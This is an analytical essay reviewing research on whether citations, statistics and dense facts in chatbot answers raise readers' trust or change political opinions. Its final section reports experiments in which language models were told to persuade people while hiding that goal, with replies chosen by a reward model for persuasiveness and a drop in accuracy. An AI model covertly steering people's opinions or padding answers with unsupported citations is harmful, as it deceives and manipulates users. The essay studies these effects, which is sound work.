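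To separate relevant citations from random ones, Ding and colleagues fitted a regression that also took account of age, education, politics and other characteristics:

trust = 0.394 × (has a citation) − 0.268 × (citation is random) + other terms

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if not. A relevant citation therefore adds 0.394. On a scale from 0 to 100 that would be about four points, compared with one and a half in Li and Aral's experiment. A random citation adds much less:

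0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

In their abstract, however, Ding and colleagues write that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". The evidence for that is weak. All the answers with random citations together scored only about 0.13 points higher than the uncited ones on a ten-point scale. The researchers don't report a test of this difference, and a rough calculation suggests that it isn't statistically significant. Its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) would be about 0.11, and a difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant.

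Even the 0.13 figure is uncertain. The regression implies an average gain of about 0.28 across relevant and random citations, but the raw averages show a gain of 0.41. Adjusting for participants' characteristics could explain some of that gap, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

A bigger problem is that the analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, when most people gave ten each. Someone who likes chatbots may give ten high scores in a row, which tells us less than high scores from ten different people. The usual correction multiplies each standard error by

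√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of ratings per person, here 10, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings from the same person. If ρ is 0.3, the standard errors nearly double. The penalty for random citations stops being significant once ρ passes about 0.16, and the gain from citations in general does so at about 0.44. Ding and colleagues don't report ρ. People tend to use rating scales in their own way, so a value above 0.16 seems likely and one above 0.44 is possible.

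### Who checked the citations

The penalty for random citations is also puzzling because they looked the same as relevant ones until someone hovered over them, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). To produce the whole penalty of 0.268, participants would have had to rate the answers they checked about 2.7 points lower than they otherwise would have. The random-citation answers they checked had an average rating of 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for cited answers. That difference would account for perhaps 0.06 of the penalty.

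Ding and colleagues found no drop in people's trust in later answers after they discovered an irrelevant source. The simplest explanation for the difference in trust between the groups is that the 87 people who got random citations happened to be slightly less trusting than the 110 who got relevant ones.

If so, the common summary may be closer to the truth than the regression suggests. Readers who don't look at a citation can't tell whether it is random or relevant, so both kinds must have the same effect on their trust. An experiment of this kind mostly measures the effect of a bracketed number and provides little evidence about how readers react to a source they can see is irrelevant.

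The best evidence on that question comes from the answers that people checked. Those with random citations scored 7.55, compared with 7.73 for uncited answers, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). Citations that turned out to be irrelevant therefore gave answers no detectable advantage over having none. But participants chose which answers to check, and they may have chosen the ones they already doubted. For the same reason, the lower ratings for checked answers don't show that checking reduces trust. Ding and colleagues themselves theorize that people check *because* they distrust an answer.

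The 9.77% figure may also overstate how much people checked citations. Moving the mouse over a bracketed number counted as a check, though this can happen by accident and shows only a web address. Of the people who saw five citations per answer, 59 out of 101 checked at least one by this measure, compared with 24 out of 96 who saw a single citation. Five citations may attract more interest than one, but people are also more likely to move the mouse over one of them by accident.

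### Newer experiments

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment. A small newer study, *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), does look at political questions. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican, with three citations or none. The topics were healthcare, the environment, gun laws, abortion, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Each participant read six screenshots of answers, three of them with citations. The analysis covered the 66 participants who called themselves liberal or conservative.

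Citations did not significantly affect trust in the chatbot's competence or morality, but political agreement did. On a seven-point scale, people rated the chatbot's competence about 0.55 points higher and its morality 0.97 points higher when the answer fitted their politics than when it went against them. Moderate answers led to about the same ratings as answers that fitted people's politics.

This looks like a failure to replicate, and the researchers suggest that citations may not help on controversial political topics. I put little weight on the null result, because 66 people reading three cited answers each could easily miss an effect as small as Li and Aral's. GPT-4o also wrote a separate reply for each version, so the wording changed along with the citations. I take the effect of agreement more seriously because it is about six times the average effect of links in Li and Aral's experiment.

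*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study of whether people accept chatbot answers. Acceptance is a closer measure of reliance than a trust rating. Six participants saw answers to trivia questions. Half the answers were wrong, and each came with a source that was either relevant or clearly unrelated. Participants accepted 60% of the answers with a relevant source and 55% of those with an unrelated one. When they had checked the source, they accepted 58% and 16%, respectively.

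That fits the idea that a bad source does little to reduce trust in an answer until someone checks it. But the numbers also imply that participants accepted almost every unchecked answer with an unrelated source and only about 62% of unchecked answers with a relevant one. Those rates should have been similar, since participants hadn't looked at the sources. Something else probably caused the difference, but with only six participants it's hard to tell what.

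In *Seeing to Think*, He and Liu (2026) ran a larger experiment in which 372 people used a chatbot to write short essays on policy questions such as universal healthcare. They compared four ways of displaying sources. All four included citations, so the results can't show whether citations raise trust. The results do suggest that layout affects critical thinking. As the number of citations grew, people who saw the sources in a sidebar beside the text wrote essays that scored higher for critical thinking than the others did.

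The two main experiments are also getting old. In Li and Aral's sample, 32% of people had never used an AI search engine. When Aral and colleagues ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025, the share in the United States that returned an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. In 2025, 92% of Google's AI answers on subjects other than Covid came with references. Readers who see links on nearly every answer may have stopped noticing them, or may now be suspicious of answers without them, but the 2024 results can't show which.

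### What a credibility rating leaves out

Neither Li and Aral nor Ding and colleagues asked participants their views on the issues, before or after, so the ratings can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Willingness to share is weak evidence of persuasion, since people readily share things that confirm what they already think.

Credibility ratings are hard to interpret on political questions because they partly measure whether readers agree with the answer. The evidence for this comes from the study of partisan chatbots and, more tentatively, from Ding and colleagues' data, where answers to political questions scored 0.31 higher than answers to other questions. Ding and colleagues think people phrased political questions in ways that invited the answers they wanted. If they are right, some of the highest credibility ratings come from readers who already agreed with the answer and so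 had the least room to be persuaded.

People's ratings of an answer and their opinions on its topic can also change independently. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Some pages included an AI summary of only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary was also in the search results below it. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits had attitudes 0.375 points more favorable on a six-point scale, and those who read about harms had attitudes 0.398 points less favorable.

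Xu and colleagues also varied whether the summary appeared at the top of the page or in the middle. Summaries at the top moved attitudes further, although the difference was clear only for summaries about harms. Position made no detectable difference to how much people said they trusted the summary (p = 0.943), so trust ratings alone would not have revealed its effect on attitudes. However, the study measured trust with a single question, which could have missed a small change, and the effect of position on attitudes was modest.

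Trust is still related to persuasion. In the same experiment, people who trusted AI more in general tended to be more influenced by the summaries. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the connection more directly by having 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversation changed people's minds less when they had first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. However, a warning about partisan bias is a much more explicit signal than a missing citation, so removing citations may not have a similar effect.

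## Why do readers rely on sources they do not open?

In the experiments on citations and trust, most participants never looked at the sources, even though researchers were paying them to judge the answers. People who use these tools for their own purposes seem to look even less often. One explanation is that readers extend their trust in a name to any text that carries it. Another is that people who lack the time or knowledge to weigh the evidence use a citation as a shortcut. A third is that trusting someone means not checking up on them. Under all three explanations, people would see a source and leave it closed, so click counts alone can't distinguish between them.

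### How often people open sources

The best measurement of how often people open cited sources comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

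Summaries may appear mostly for questions that need no click anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the gap in ordinary clicks remained after accounting for search wording and differences between people, but it makes no causal claim. The 1% figure is also approximate. Pew counted only the first three cited links, and it reran the March searches in April to see what the pages contained, so some people may have originally seen a different summary.

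Readers rarely opened cited sources even before chatbots were widely used. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged four weeks of reading on English Wikipedia in 2019. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views, or about one in 345. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones. Wikipedia's articles cited 24 million different web addresses, and nobody clicked 93% of them during the month.

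Wikipedia readers clicked references more often on short articles (0.68% of views) than on comparable long ones (0.27%), and more often on articles of lower quality. Piccardi and colleagues think people follow references when the article lacks the information they came for. If so, people open sources more often to find missing details than to check doubtful claims, and they will rarely click the citations in a chatbot answer that seems complete, whether or not it is right.

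Evidence on chatbots is more limited. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* reports on a leaked OpenAI file about links to publishers' pages. ChatGPT displayed links to one of the top pages 610,775 times, and users clicked 4,238 times, a rate of 0.69%. The highest rate for any page was 1.68%.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. Their click rate on references was still only about 12% for ChatGPT, the chatbot whose references they used most. Yet they gave most of the chatbots satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the pattern matches the larger studies.

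People report clicking far more often than Pew measured. In a survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. The two studies cover different countries, and Pew counted visits, not people, but these differences can hardly explain the whole gap. If a third of users clicked on even one visit in four, the overall rate would be about 8%.

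The institute's 2026 survey gives a much lower figure. According to The Decoder, 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. But that 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey claimed to click through.

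### A trusted name

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment on source credibility. Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students articles on four current disputes, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. Some students saw a name that most of the class trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same text with a distrusted name, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

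Among the 61 students who attended all three sessions, opinions moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was not. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz questions correctly, so the source seems to have affected what they accepted but not what they learned. The effect varied greatly by topic. On submarines, the net shift was 36.0% with the trusted source and zero with the distrusted one, but on the future of movie theaters it was slightly larger with the distrusted source.

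Some of the sources were fictitious. Hovland and Weiss don't say which, but one was presumably the *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine*, whose name resembles that of a real medical journal. In the survey before the experiment, 94.7% of students rated it trustworthy, the highest score of the eight sources, just ahead of Oppenheimer. This resembles the case of the Harwick Institute, since the students can have known little about the journal except that its name sounded right.

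No group in the experiment read the articles without a named source, so the difference could come entirely from students rejecting *Pravda* and the other low-credibility sources. Hovland and Weiss leaned toward that explanation. Chatbots rarely cite sources their readers distrust, so the more useful comparison for them is between a respectable source and no source.

The difference had also disappeared four weeks later, when the net changes were about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. Researchers call a delayed rise in agreement with a discredited message the sleeper effect. In a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), Kumkale and Albarracín found that it occurs mainly when the arguments and the discrediting information both have a strong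 initial impact. It was larger when people learned about the bad source after reading the message. People who open a chatbot's links usually do so after reading its answer, so finding a worthless source might protect them only for a while.

### A shortcut when judging is hard

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo explain reliance on sources with their elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking through an argument. People who are able and motivated to think an argument through are persuaded mainly by its quality. Others rely on cues that take little effort to assess, such as the speaker's expertise.

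In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. Some students thought it would start the next year and affect them, while others thought it was ten years away. Students who thought the exam was far off responded more to whether the proposal came from a national education commission or a high school class, while those who thought it was close responded more to the strength of the arguments.

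According to Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, most theories of persuasion predict that people with little ability or motivation to think about a message will give more weight to its source. If so, citations in a chatbot answer about rent control should matter most to readers who know little about the subject and don't rent. Li and Aral found that links raised ratings more among people without a college degree, which is consistent with this prediction, but education is only a rough measure of the ability to judge a particular claim.

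The evidence for the model is more mixed than its place in textbooks suggests. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) retested a related prediction, that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of an argument. Across 20 groups of students and an online sample, strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the difference was no larger among people who enjoy thinking. In *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications* (2017), Luttrell, Petty and Xu argued that the procedure was a poor test, and found the predicted pattern with one they considered better. The broad idea may well be right, but the results evidently depend on the details of the experiment, so it's risky to assume they carry over to chatbots.

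### Trust as not checking

The philosopher Annette Baier described trust differently in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her view, you trust someone when you leave something you care about in their hands and accept that they could let you down, because you don't expect them to. Someone who hires a babysitter but watches every minute on a camera doesn't really trust the babysitter.

Ding and colleagues adopted Baier's idea that trust shows in a lack of monitoring. A citation gives readers a way to monitor the chatbot, which may reassure them even if they never use it. Opening the citation suggests that a reader no longer trusts the chatbot, which would explain the lower ratings from people who checked. But people also leave sources unopened for reasons other than trust. Someone who asks about rent control out of curiosity may skip the link because the answer doesn't matter to them, and that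 person would count as trusting in the click data.

Baier also separated trust from mere reliance. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose daily routine was so regular that his neighbors could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Readers may rely on a chatbot in this way rather than trust it. They need only have found that answers with sources usually turn out fine, and don't have to believe that the chatbot or the company behind it means well.

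### What sources and statistics add to a human speaker's case

Hovland and Weiss left open whether naming a source works better than naming none. O'Keefe (1998), in *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect*, pooled experiments that compared messages that named their sources with messages that gave the same information without naming them. He expressed the differences as correlations (r), where 0 means that naming sources made no difference.

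| Outcome | What differed between the messages | Comparisons | People | Average r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Only the named sources | 13 | 2,106 | 0.073 | 0.018 to 0.128 |
| Persuasion | Sources and something else | 10 | 3,252 | 0.050 | −0.043 to 0.144 |
| Credibility | Only the named sources | 4 | 553 | 0.169 | 0.028 to 0.311 |
| Credibility | Sources and something else | 6 | 2,048 | 0.009 | −0.170 to 0.188 |

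The first row is the most useful. Its correlation of 0.073 equals a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations between people who saw the sources and people who didn't. If opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 25, naming sources would move them by a little under four points. That effect is small but typical for this field. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed many such choices and found that the median of their average effects was about r = 0.10. They also found that a choice that works better on average could easily work worse in a particular case.

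The estimate for credibility is more than twice the estimate for persuasion, which would fit the idea that sources improve ratings more than they change minds. But it rests on four comparisons, and the two intervals overlap.

O'Keefe used the same research to examine how sources persuade. If they worked by making the speaker seem more credible, speakers with low credibility should have gained the most, because they had the most room to improve. He found no such pattern, although the data were poor. He therefore thought a source might directly strengthen the argument it backs. Readers might examine the source, in which case a weak one should make the message less persuasive, or they might treat any source as a good sign, in which case even a weak one should help. The few experiments with weak sources had conflicting results. In one, citing poor sources seemed to make a message less persuasive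 than citing none, and in another, citing sources of low credibility made it more persuasive.

Older research doesn't explain why readers rely on sources they do not open, which is the most important question about fabricated and unsupported citations. Nearly all the messages O'Keefe reviewed cited sources that people were likely to respect. His results show that citing a source that looks good makes a message slightly more persuasive.

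Work on statistics shows similarly small effects. *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (Allen and Preiss, 1997) found that statistics persuaded people slightly more than stories did, with an average r of about 0.10. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Both meta-analyses compare numbers with stories, so they don't show how much more persuasive a claim becomes when a number is added to it.

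*Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people take a more precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is confident. A reader may therefore assume that whoever wrote "12%" knew more than someone who wrote "about a tenth". Expertise can reverse the effect. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) studied opening prices in negotiations over things like houses and jewelry. The more precise the opening price was, the closer amateurs' counteroffers were to it. The same was true of experts only up to a point, after which they took the extra digits as a sign of incompetence.

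There is also some evidence that precision may matter little to readers' trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people on topics that included immigration and global warming. Telling people that a figure was uncertain reduced their trust in it only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words. If false precision were a powerful source of trust, giving a numerical range instead of a single figure should have reduced trust more.

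### Brain images and trivial graphs

Two well-known findings seemed to show that people are persuaded by anything that looks scientific. In *Seeing is Believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) had students read short articles with weak reasoning. One article claimed that watching television helps with math because both activities use the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning higher when the article came with a brain scan than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

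Michael, Newman and colleagues tried to build on this finding but couldn't reproduce it. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), they reported ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and combined them with the original data. In the combined data, the brain image raised ratings by about 0.07 points on a four-point scale, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.14.

In *Blinded with Science*, Tal and Wansink (2016) told people about a new drug and gave some of them a simple graph that repeated information from the text. About 97% of those who saw the graph believed that the drug worked, compared with 68% of the others. The experiment had only 61 participants, and Cornell University later concluded that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research, including misreporting data.

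Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications with 623 people in total for *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017). Adding the chart did not make the text more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so. The chart seemed to help people understand the drug's effect, though probably only very slightly.

Scientific-looking text can still have an effect, although these failures rule out the theory that any scientific decoration persuades. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues added irrelevant sentences about the brain to explanations of human behavior. Students rated the explanations higher, including the bad ones, and adding a brain scan made no further difference. Unlike a picture beside the text, a sentence about the brain looks like part of the explanation.

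A citation is more like the sentence than the picture. "A 2021 report by the Harwick Institute found" implies that someone investigated the question, which, if true, would be a good reason to believe the claim. The replications are a reason to doubt that a bracketed number or a row of website icons has much effect as decoration. They are weaker evidence about the effect of named studies and figures in the text. They are also a reason to be cautious about small experiments with striking results, which are still common in this field.

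### How much should a citation count?

Whether it makes sense to rely on unopened sources depends on how often false claims come with citations. The numbers in the following example are all invented.

Suppose that human writers give a source for 80% of their true claims and 20% of their false ones. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 80 true and 20 false claims would then have a citation. For a reader who otherwise has no idea whether a claim is true, seeing a citation therefore raises the chance that it is true from 50% to 80%, even if the reader never opens the source.

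Now suppose that a chatbot gives a source for 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. Out of the same 200 claims, 95 true and 90 false ones have a citation, and the chance that a cited claim is true is 95 out of 185, or about 51%. The citation has told the reader almost nothing. The general rule is:

odds after seeing a citation = odds before × (share of true claims with a citation ÷ share of false claims with a citation)

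The last part is 4 for the human writers and about 1.06 for the chatbot. The number of citations the chatbot gives, even for true claims, matters only if its false claims have them less often.

Most people think a chatbot is more likely to be right than wrong, so the table also includes a reader who starts out 90% sure that it is right.

| Belief before | What the reader sees | Chance it's true, human writers | Chance it's true, chatbot |
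|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A citation | 80% | 51% |
| 50% | No citation | 20% | 33% |
| 90% | A citation | 97% | 90% |
| 90% | No citation | 69% | 82% |

The reader who starts out 90% sure that a claim is true is right to believe it when the chatbot cites a source, but the citation adds little reason to do so. If this reader gives the citation as much weight as one written by a human, they will be 97% sure. They will expect about one cited claim in 37 to be false, when the real share is about one in 11.

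In this example, readers also learn more from a missing citation than from a citation. A missing citation halves the odds that the chatbot's claim is true, because claims without a source are more often false. But few claims lack a citation, so readers can rarely use this signal.

For real chatbots, the shares of true and false claims that carry citations are unknown. Citations are common. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined 1,140 answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and only 7.3% had no citation. But chatbots that cite more don't seem to be clearly more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots that were told to cite their sources, and each did so in at least 84.7% of answers. Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and was third in accuracy at 93.7%, while GPT-5 cited in 97.8% of answers and was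 fifth at 85.0%. The correlation between the two rankings was weak (0.31) and, with only six chatbots, could easily be chance. It also compares different chatbots, whereas filling in the numbers in the example would require sorting a single chatbot's claims into true and false and counting the citations in each group.

### Sensible habit or carelessness?

If the example is roughly right, trusting a citation without opening it used to be sensible but no longer is. A writer who wanted to cite a source for a false claim had to find one that seemed to support it or risk their reputation by making one up, whereas a language model can produce a reference as easily for a false claim as for a true one.

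Readers of published work could also count on each other to check sources. If an article gets 10,000 views a month and readers click a reference in 0.29% of them, someone opens a source about 29 times a month. They won't all open the same one, but a bad reference that stays up for years has some chance of meeting a reader who complains. People still open sources about as rarely as before, but a chatbot usually writes its answer for one person, so if that person doesn't check a source, no other reader will.

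The less charitable view is that readers are careless and could avoid many mistakes with a little effort. The best evidence for this is *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong, and half came with working links, most of which led to accurate and relevant pages. People opened a link for only 26% of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, those who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't.

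People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may come from more careful people being better at the task anyway. But links also helped when Kim and colleagues compared everyone who had them with everyone who didn't, which avoids this problem. When answers came without an explanation, links cut the share of people who went along with a wrong answer from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. Links did more good than harm in this experiment, where the sources were mostly good and a right answer existed.

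The same experiment also gives some support to the kinder view. Several people wrote that links made Theta more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag". Twenty-nine said they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no sources. Like the reader in the example, these people used the presence or absence of a source as information. Doing so misled them a little, since links raised their confidence by half a point on a seven-point scale even when Theta was wrong.

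Both views can be partly true. Wikipedia's click rates suggest that most people never checked sources much, so chatbots can't have made them careless. But the gap between what people tell surveys and what Pew recorded suggests that many believe they check more than they do, which is hard to call sensible. Opening a source also often isn't enough to catch an error. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the chatbot, Theta, was wrong, people who opened at least one link still got 63% of the questions wrong.

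## Do dense facts and statistics change political opinions?

Talking to a chatbot about politics changes people's opinions, by about nine points out of 100 on average in the largest set of experiments. Chatbots told to argue with facts and evidence changed opinions by about two points more than chatbots told only to be persuasive. It is less clear that the number of facts caused this difference. Most of the evidence comes from two December 2025 papers, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, and a 2026 follow-up to the *Science* paper.

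### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with British adults. The paper's total of 76,977 participants counts many people more than once. The experiments included 42,357 different people.

Each participant saw one of 707 policy positions, such as that the UK should build homes on low-quality green belt land. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Then they chatted with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them without revealing this goal, and answered the same questions again. A control group chatted about a harmless topic, such as cats or iPhones. On average, people in the political chats ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than the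 control group did.

The researchers also randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for personal stories, appeals to the participant's moral values, evidence of what other people think, or "deep canvassing" (drawing out someone's views before arguing). The facts prompt told the model to lead with its strongest evidence, choose facts the person was unlikely to know, correct misconceptions and "cite specific studies and expert opinions".

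The facts prompt was the most persuasive, moving opinions 10.60 points more than a chat about cats did. The basic prompt moved them 8.34 points more, so the facts prompt's effect was 27% larger. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points, while deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic prompt. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

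A conversation with GPT-4o also moved opinions more than a 200-word message from the same model, by about 9 points compared with 6.1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those studies were smaller.

### How the researchers counted and checked claims

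The researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from 668,823 chatbot messages, leaving out common knowledge. They then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and counted those above 50 as accurate.

To test this method, they hired two professional fact-checkers to go through 198 messages by hand. The table shows how closely the counts and ratings agreed, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

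| Comparison | Number of claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software and fact-checker A | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Software and fact-checker B | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Software and the average of both | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Fact-checker A and fact-checker B | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The software's ratings matched the professionals' ratings about as well as the professionals' matched each other. But all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the first experiment, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on models that make more mistakes. The high correlation also shows only that the software and the people ranked messages similarly, and the software could still be consistently stricter or more lenient.

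The standard for rating claims as accurate may have changed over time. The second and third experiments used the same issues and the same eight prompts, and two of the models appeared in both. Between the two experiments, the share of claims rated accurate rose from 80% to 89% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and from 70% to 81% for GPT-4.5. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments.

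### How much did each claim add?

Prompts that led to more claims tended to persuade people more. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The pattern also held when the researchers replaced the claim count with participants' ratings of how much they had learned.

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated how much of the difference between all their experimental conditions the number of claims could account for. A condition here is a combination of model, training, prompt and personalization. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition, and used that number to predict people's final opinions. Then they compared this prediction with a baseline that ignored claims, and with a prediction that drew directly on each condition's average opinion change. The calculation amounts to:

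share explained = (R² with claims − R² baseline) ÷ (R² upper bound − R² baseline)

R², the share of the variation in opinions that a prediction accounts for, was 44% across all conditions and 75% among commercial models such as GPT-4o and Grok-3. These percentages describe differences between conditions, not how much facts contributed to any one person's change of mind.

Even if each claim adds 0.30 points, the 5.6 claims in an average conversation would account for only 1.7 points of the 9.4-point effect. This estimate assumes that the same rate applies down to zero claims, which the experiments didn't test directly. Still, it suggests that a chatbot can persuade people without citing many facts.

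### Is density the cause?

The researchers assigned prompts at random, so the facts prompt as a whole caused more persuasion than the basic one. But they did not assign the number of claims at random, and the prompts changed much more than that number. A model with the facts prompt also chose information that was new to the person, explained it simply and answered likely objections, any of which could have persuaded people. A deep-canvassing model spent its first few replies asking questions, which left less time both to make claims and to argue.

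The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across prompts is also uncertain. The best estimate is 0.77, but the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be very weak or almost perfect. (A preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gives 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) There were only eight prompts, and one produced far more claims than the others, so a single unusual prompt could strongly affect the result.

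The paper's supplementary results allow a rough check of whether the claims themselves persuade people. If they do, an extra claim should add about the same amount of persuasion whichever model makes it. The table compares models in the third experiment, and its last column is the middle column divided by the first.

| Comparison | Extra claims | Extra persuasion (points) | Points per extra claim |
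|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), facts prompt against other prompts | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.5, facts prompt against other prompts | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.36 |
| Grok-3, facts prompt against other prompts | 22.2 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o, other prompts | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| Grok-3 against GPT-4o, other prompts | 10.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Grok-3 doesn't fit the pattern of about 0.30 points of persuasion per additional claim. Without the facts prompt, it made ten more claims per conversation than GPT-4o, which should have made it about three points more persuasive. The difference was only half a point, which could be due to chance, and the upper end of the interval was 1.4 points. The facts prompt added 22 claims to Grok-3's conversations but increased persuasion by less than half of what the pattern predicts. That last estimate is imprecise because only 234 people talked to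 Grok-3 with the facts prompt.

One possible explanation is that people stop taking facts in. Participants who talked to Grok-3 didn't report learning significantly more than those who talked to GPT-4o, even though Grok-3 made more claims. Another is that Grok-3's claims may have been less accurate, or that it may have differed in tone, structure or choice of arguments. Making more claims doesn't seem to be enough to change opinions.

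The reward-model results also fit the idea that dense facts persuade people less well than they first appear to. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to score possible replies by their predicted effect on someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points for the two open-source Llama models, and made the smaller one, which has 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

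The paper presents this as further evidence for density because the selected replies contained more claims, but the difference was only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. For the commercial models in the third experiment, the same calculation would explain 0.10 points of a 0.80-point gain. The reward model must have mostly selected replies for some other quality, which can't be identified from the claim count.

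The safest conclusion is that using evidence to argue makes a chatbot more persuasive, and that the number of claims it makes is a rough measure of how much it relies on evidence.

### The cost in accuracy

The software rated 81% of the claims in these conversations as accurate. But the facts prompt, an instruction to provide high-quality evidence, tended to make the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% under the facts prompt for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. Grok-3's share fell the most, by about 28 percentage points.

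This could happen because a model has only a limited number of well-known facts to use on, say, vehicle charging points or court backlogs. After those, it may have to use details it reproduces less reliably. The experiments don't test this explanation, but it would fit the evidence that models get obscure references wrong more often than famous ones.

Training had mixed effects on accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points, but training these models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them significantly more persuasive.

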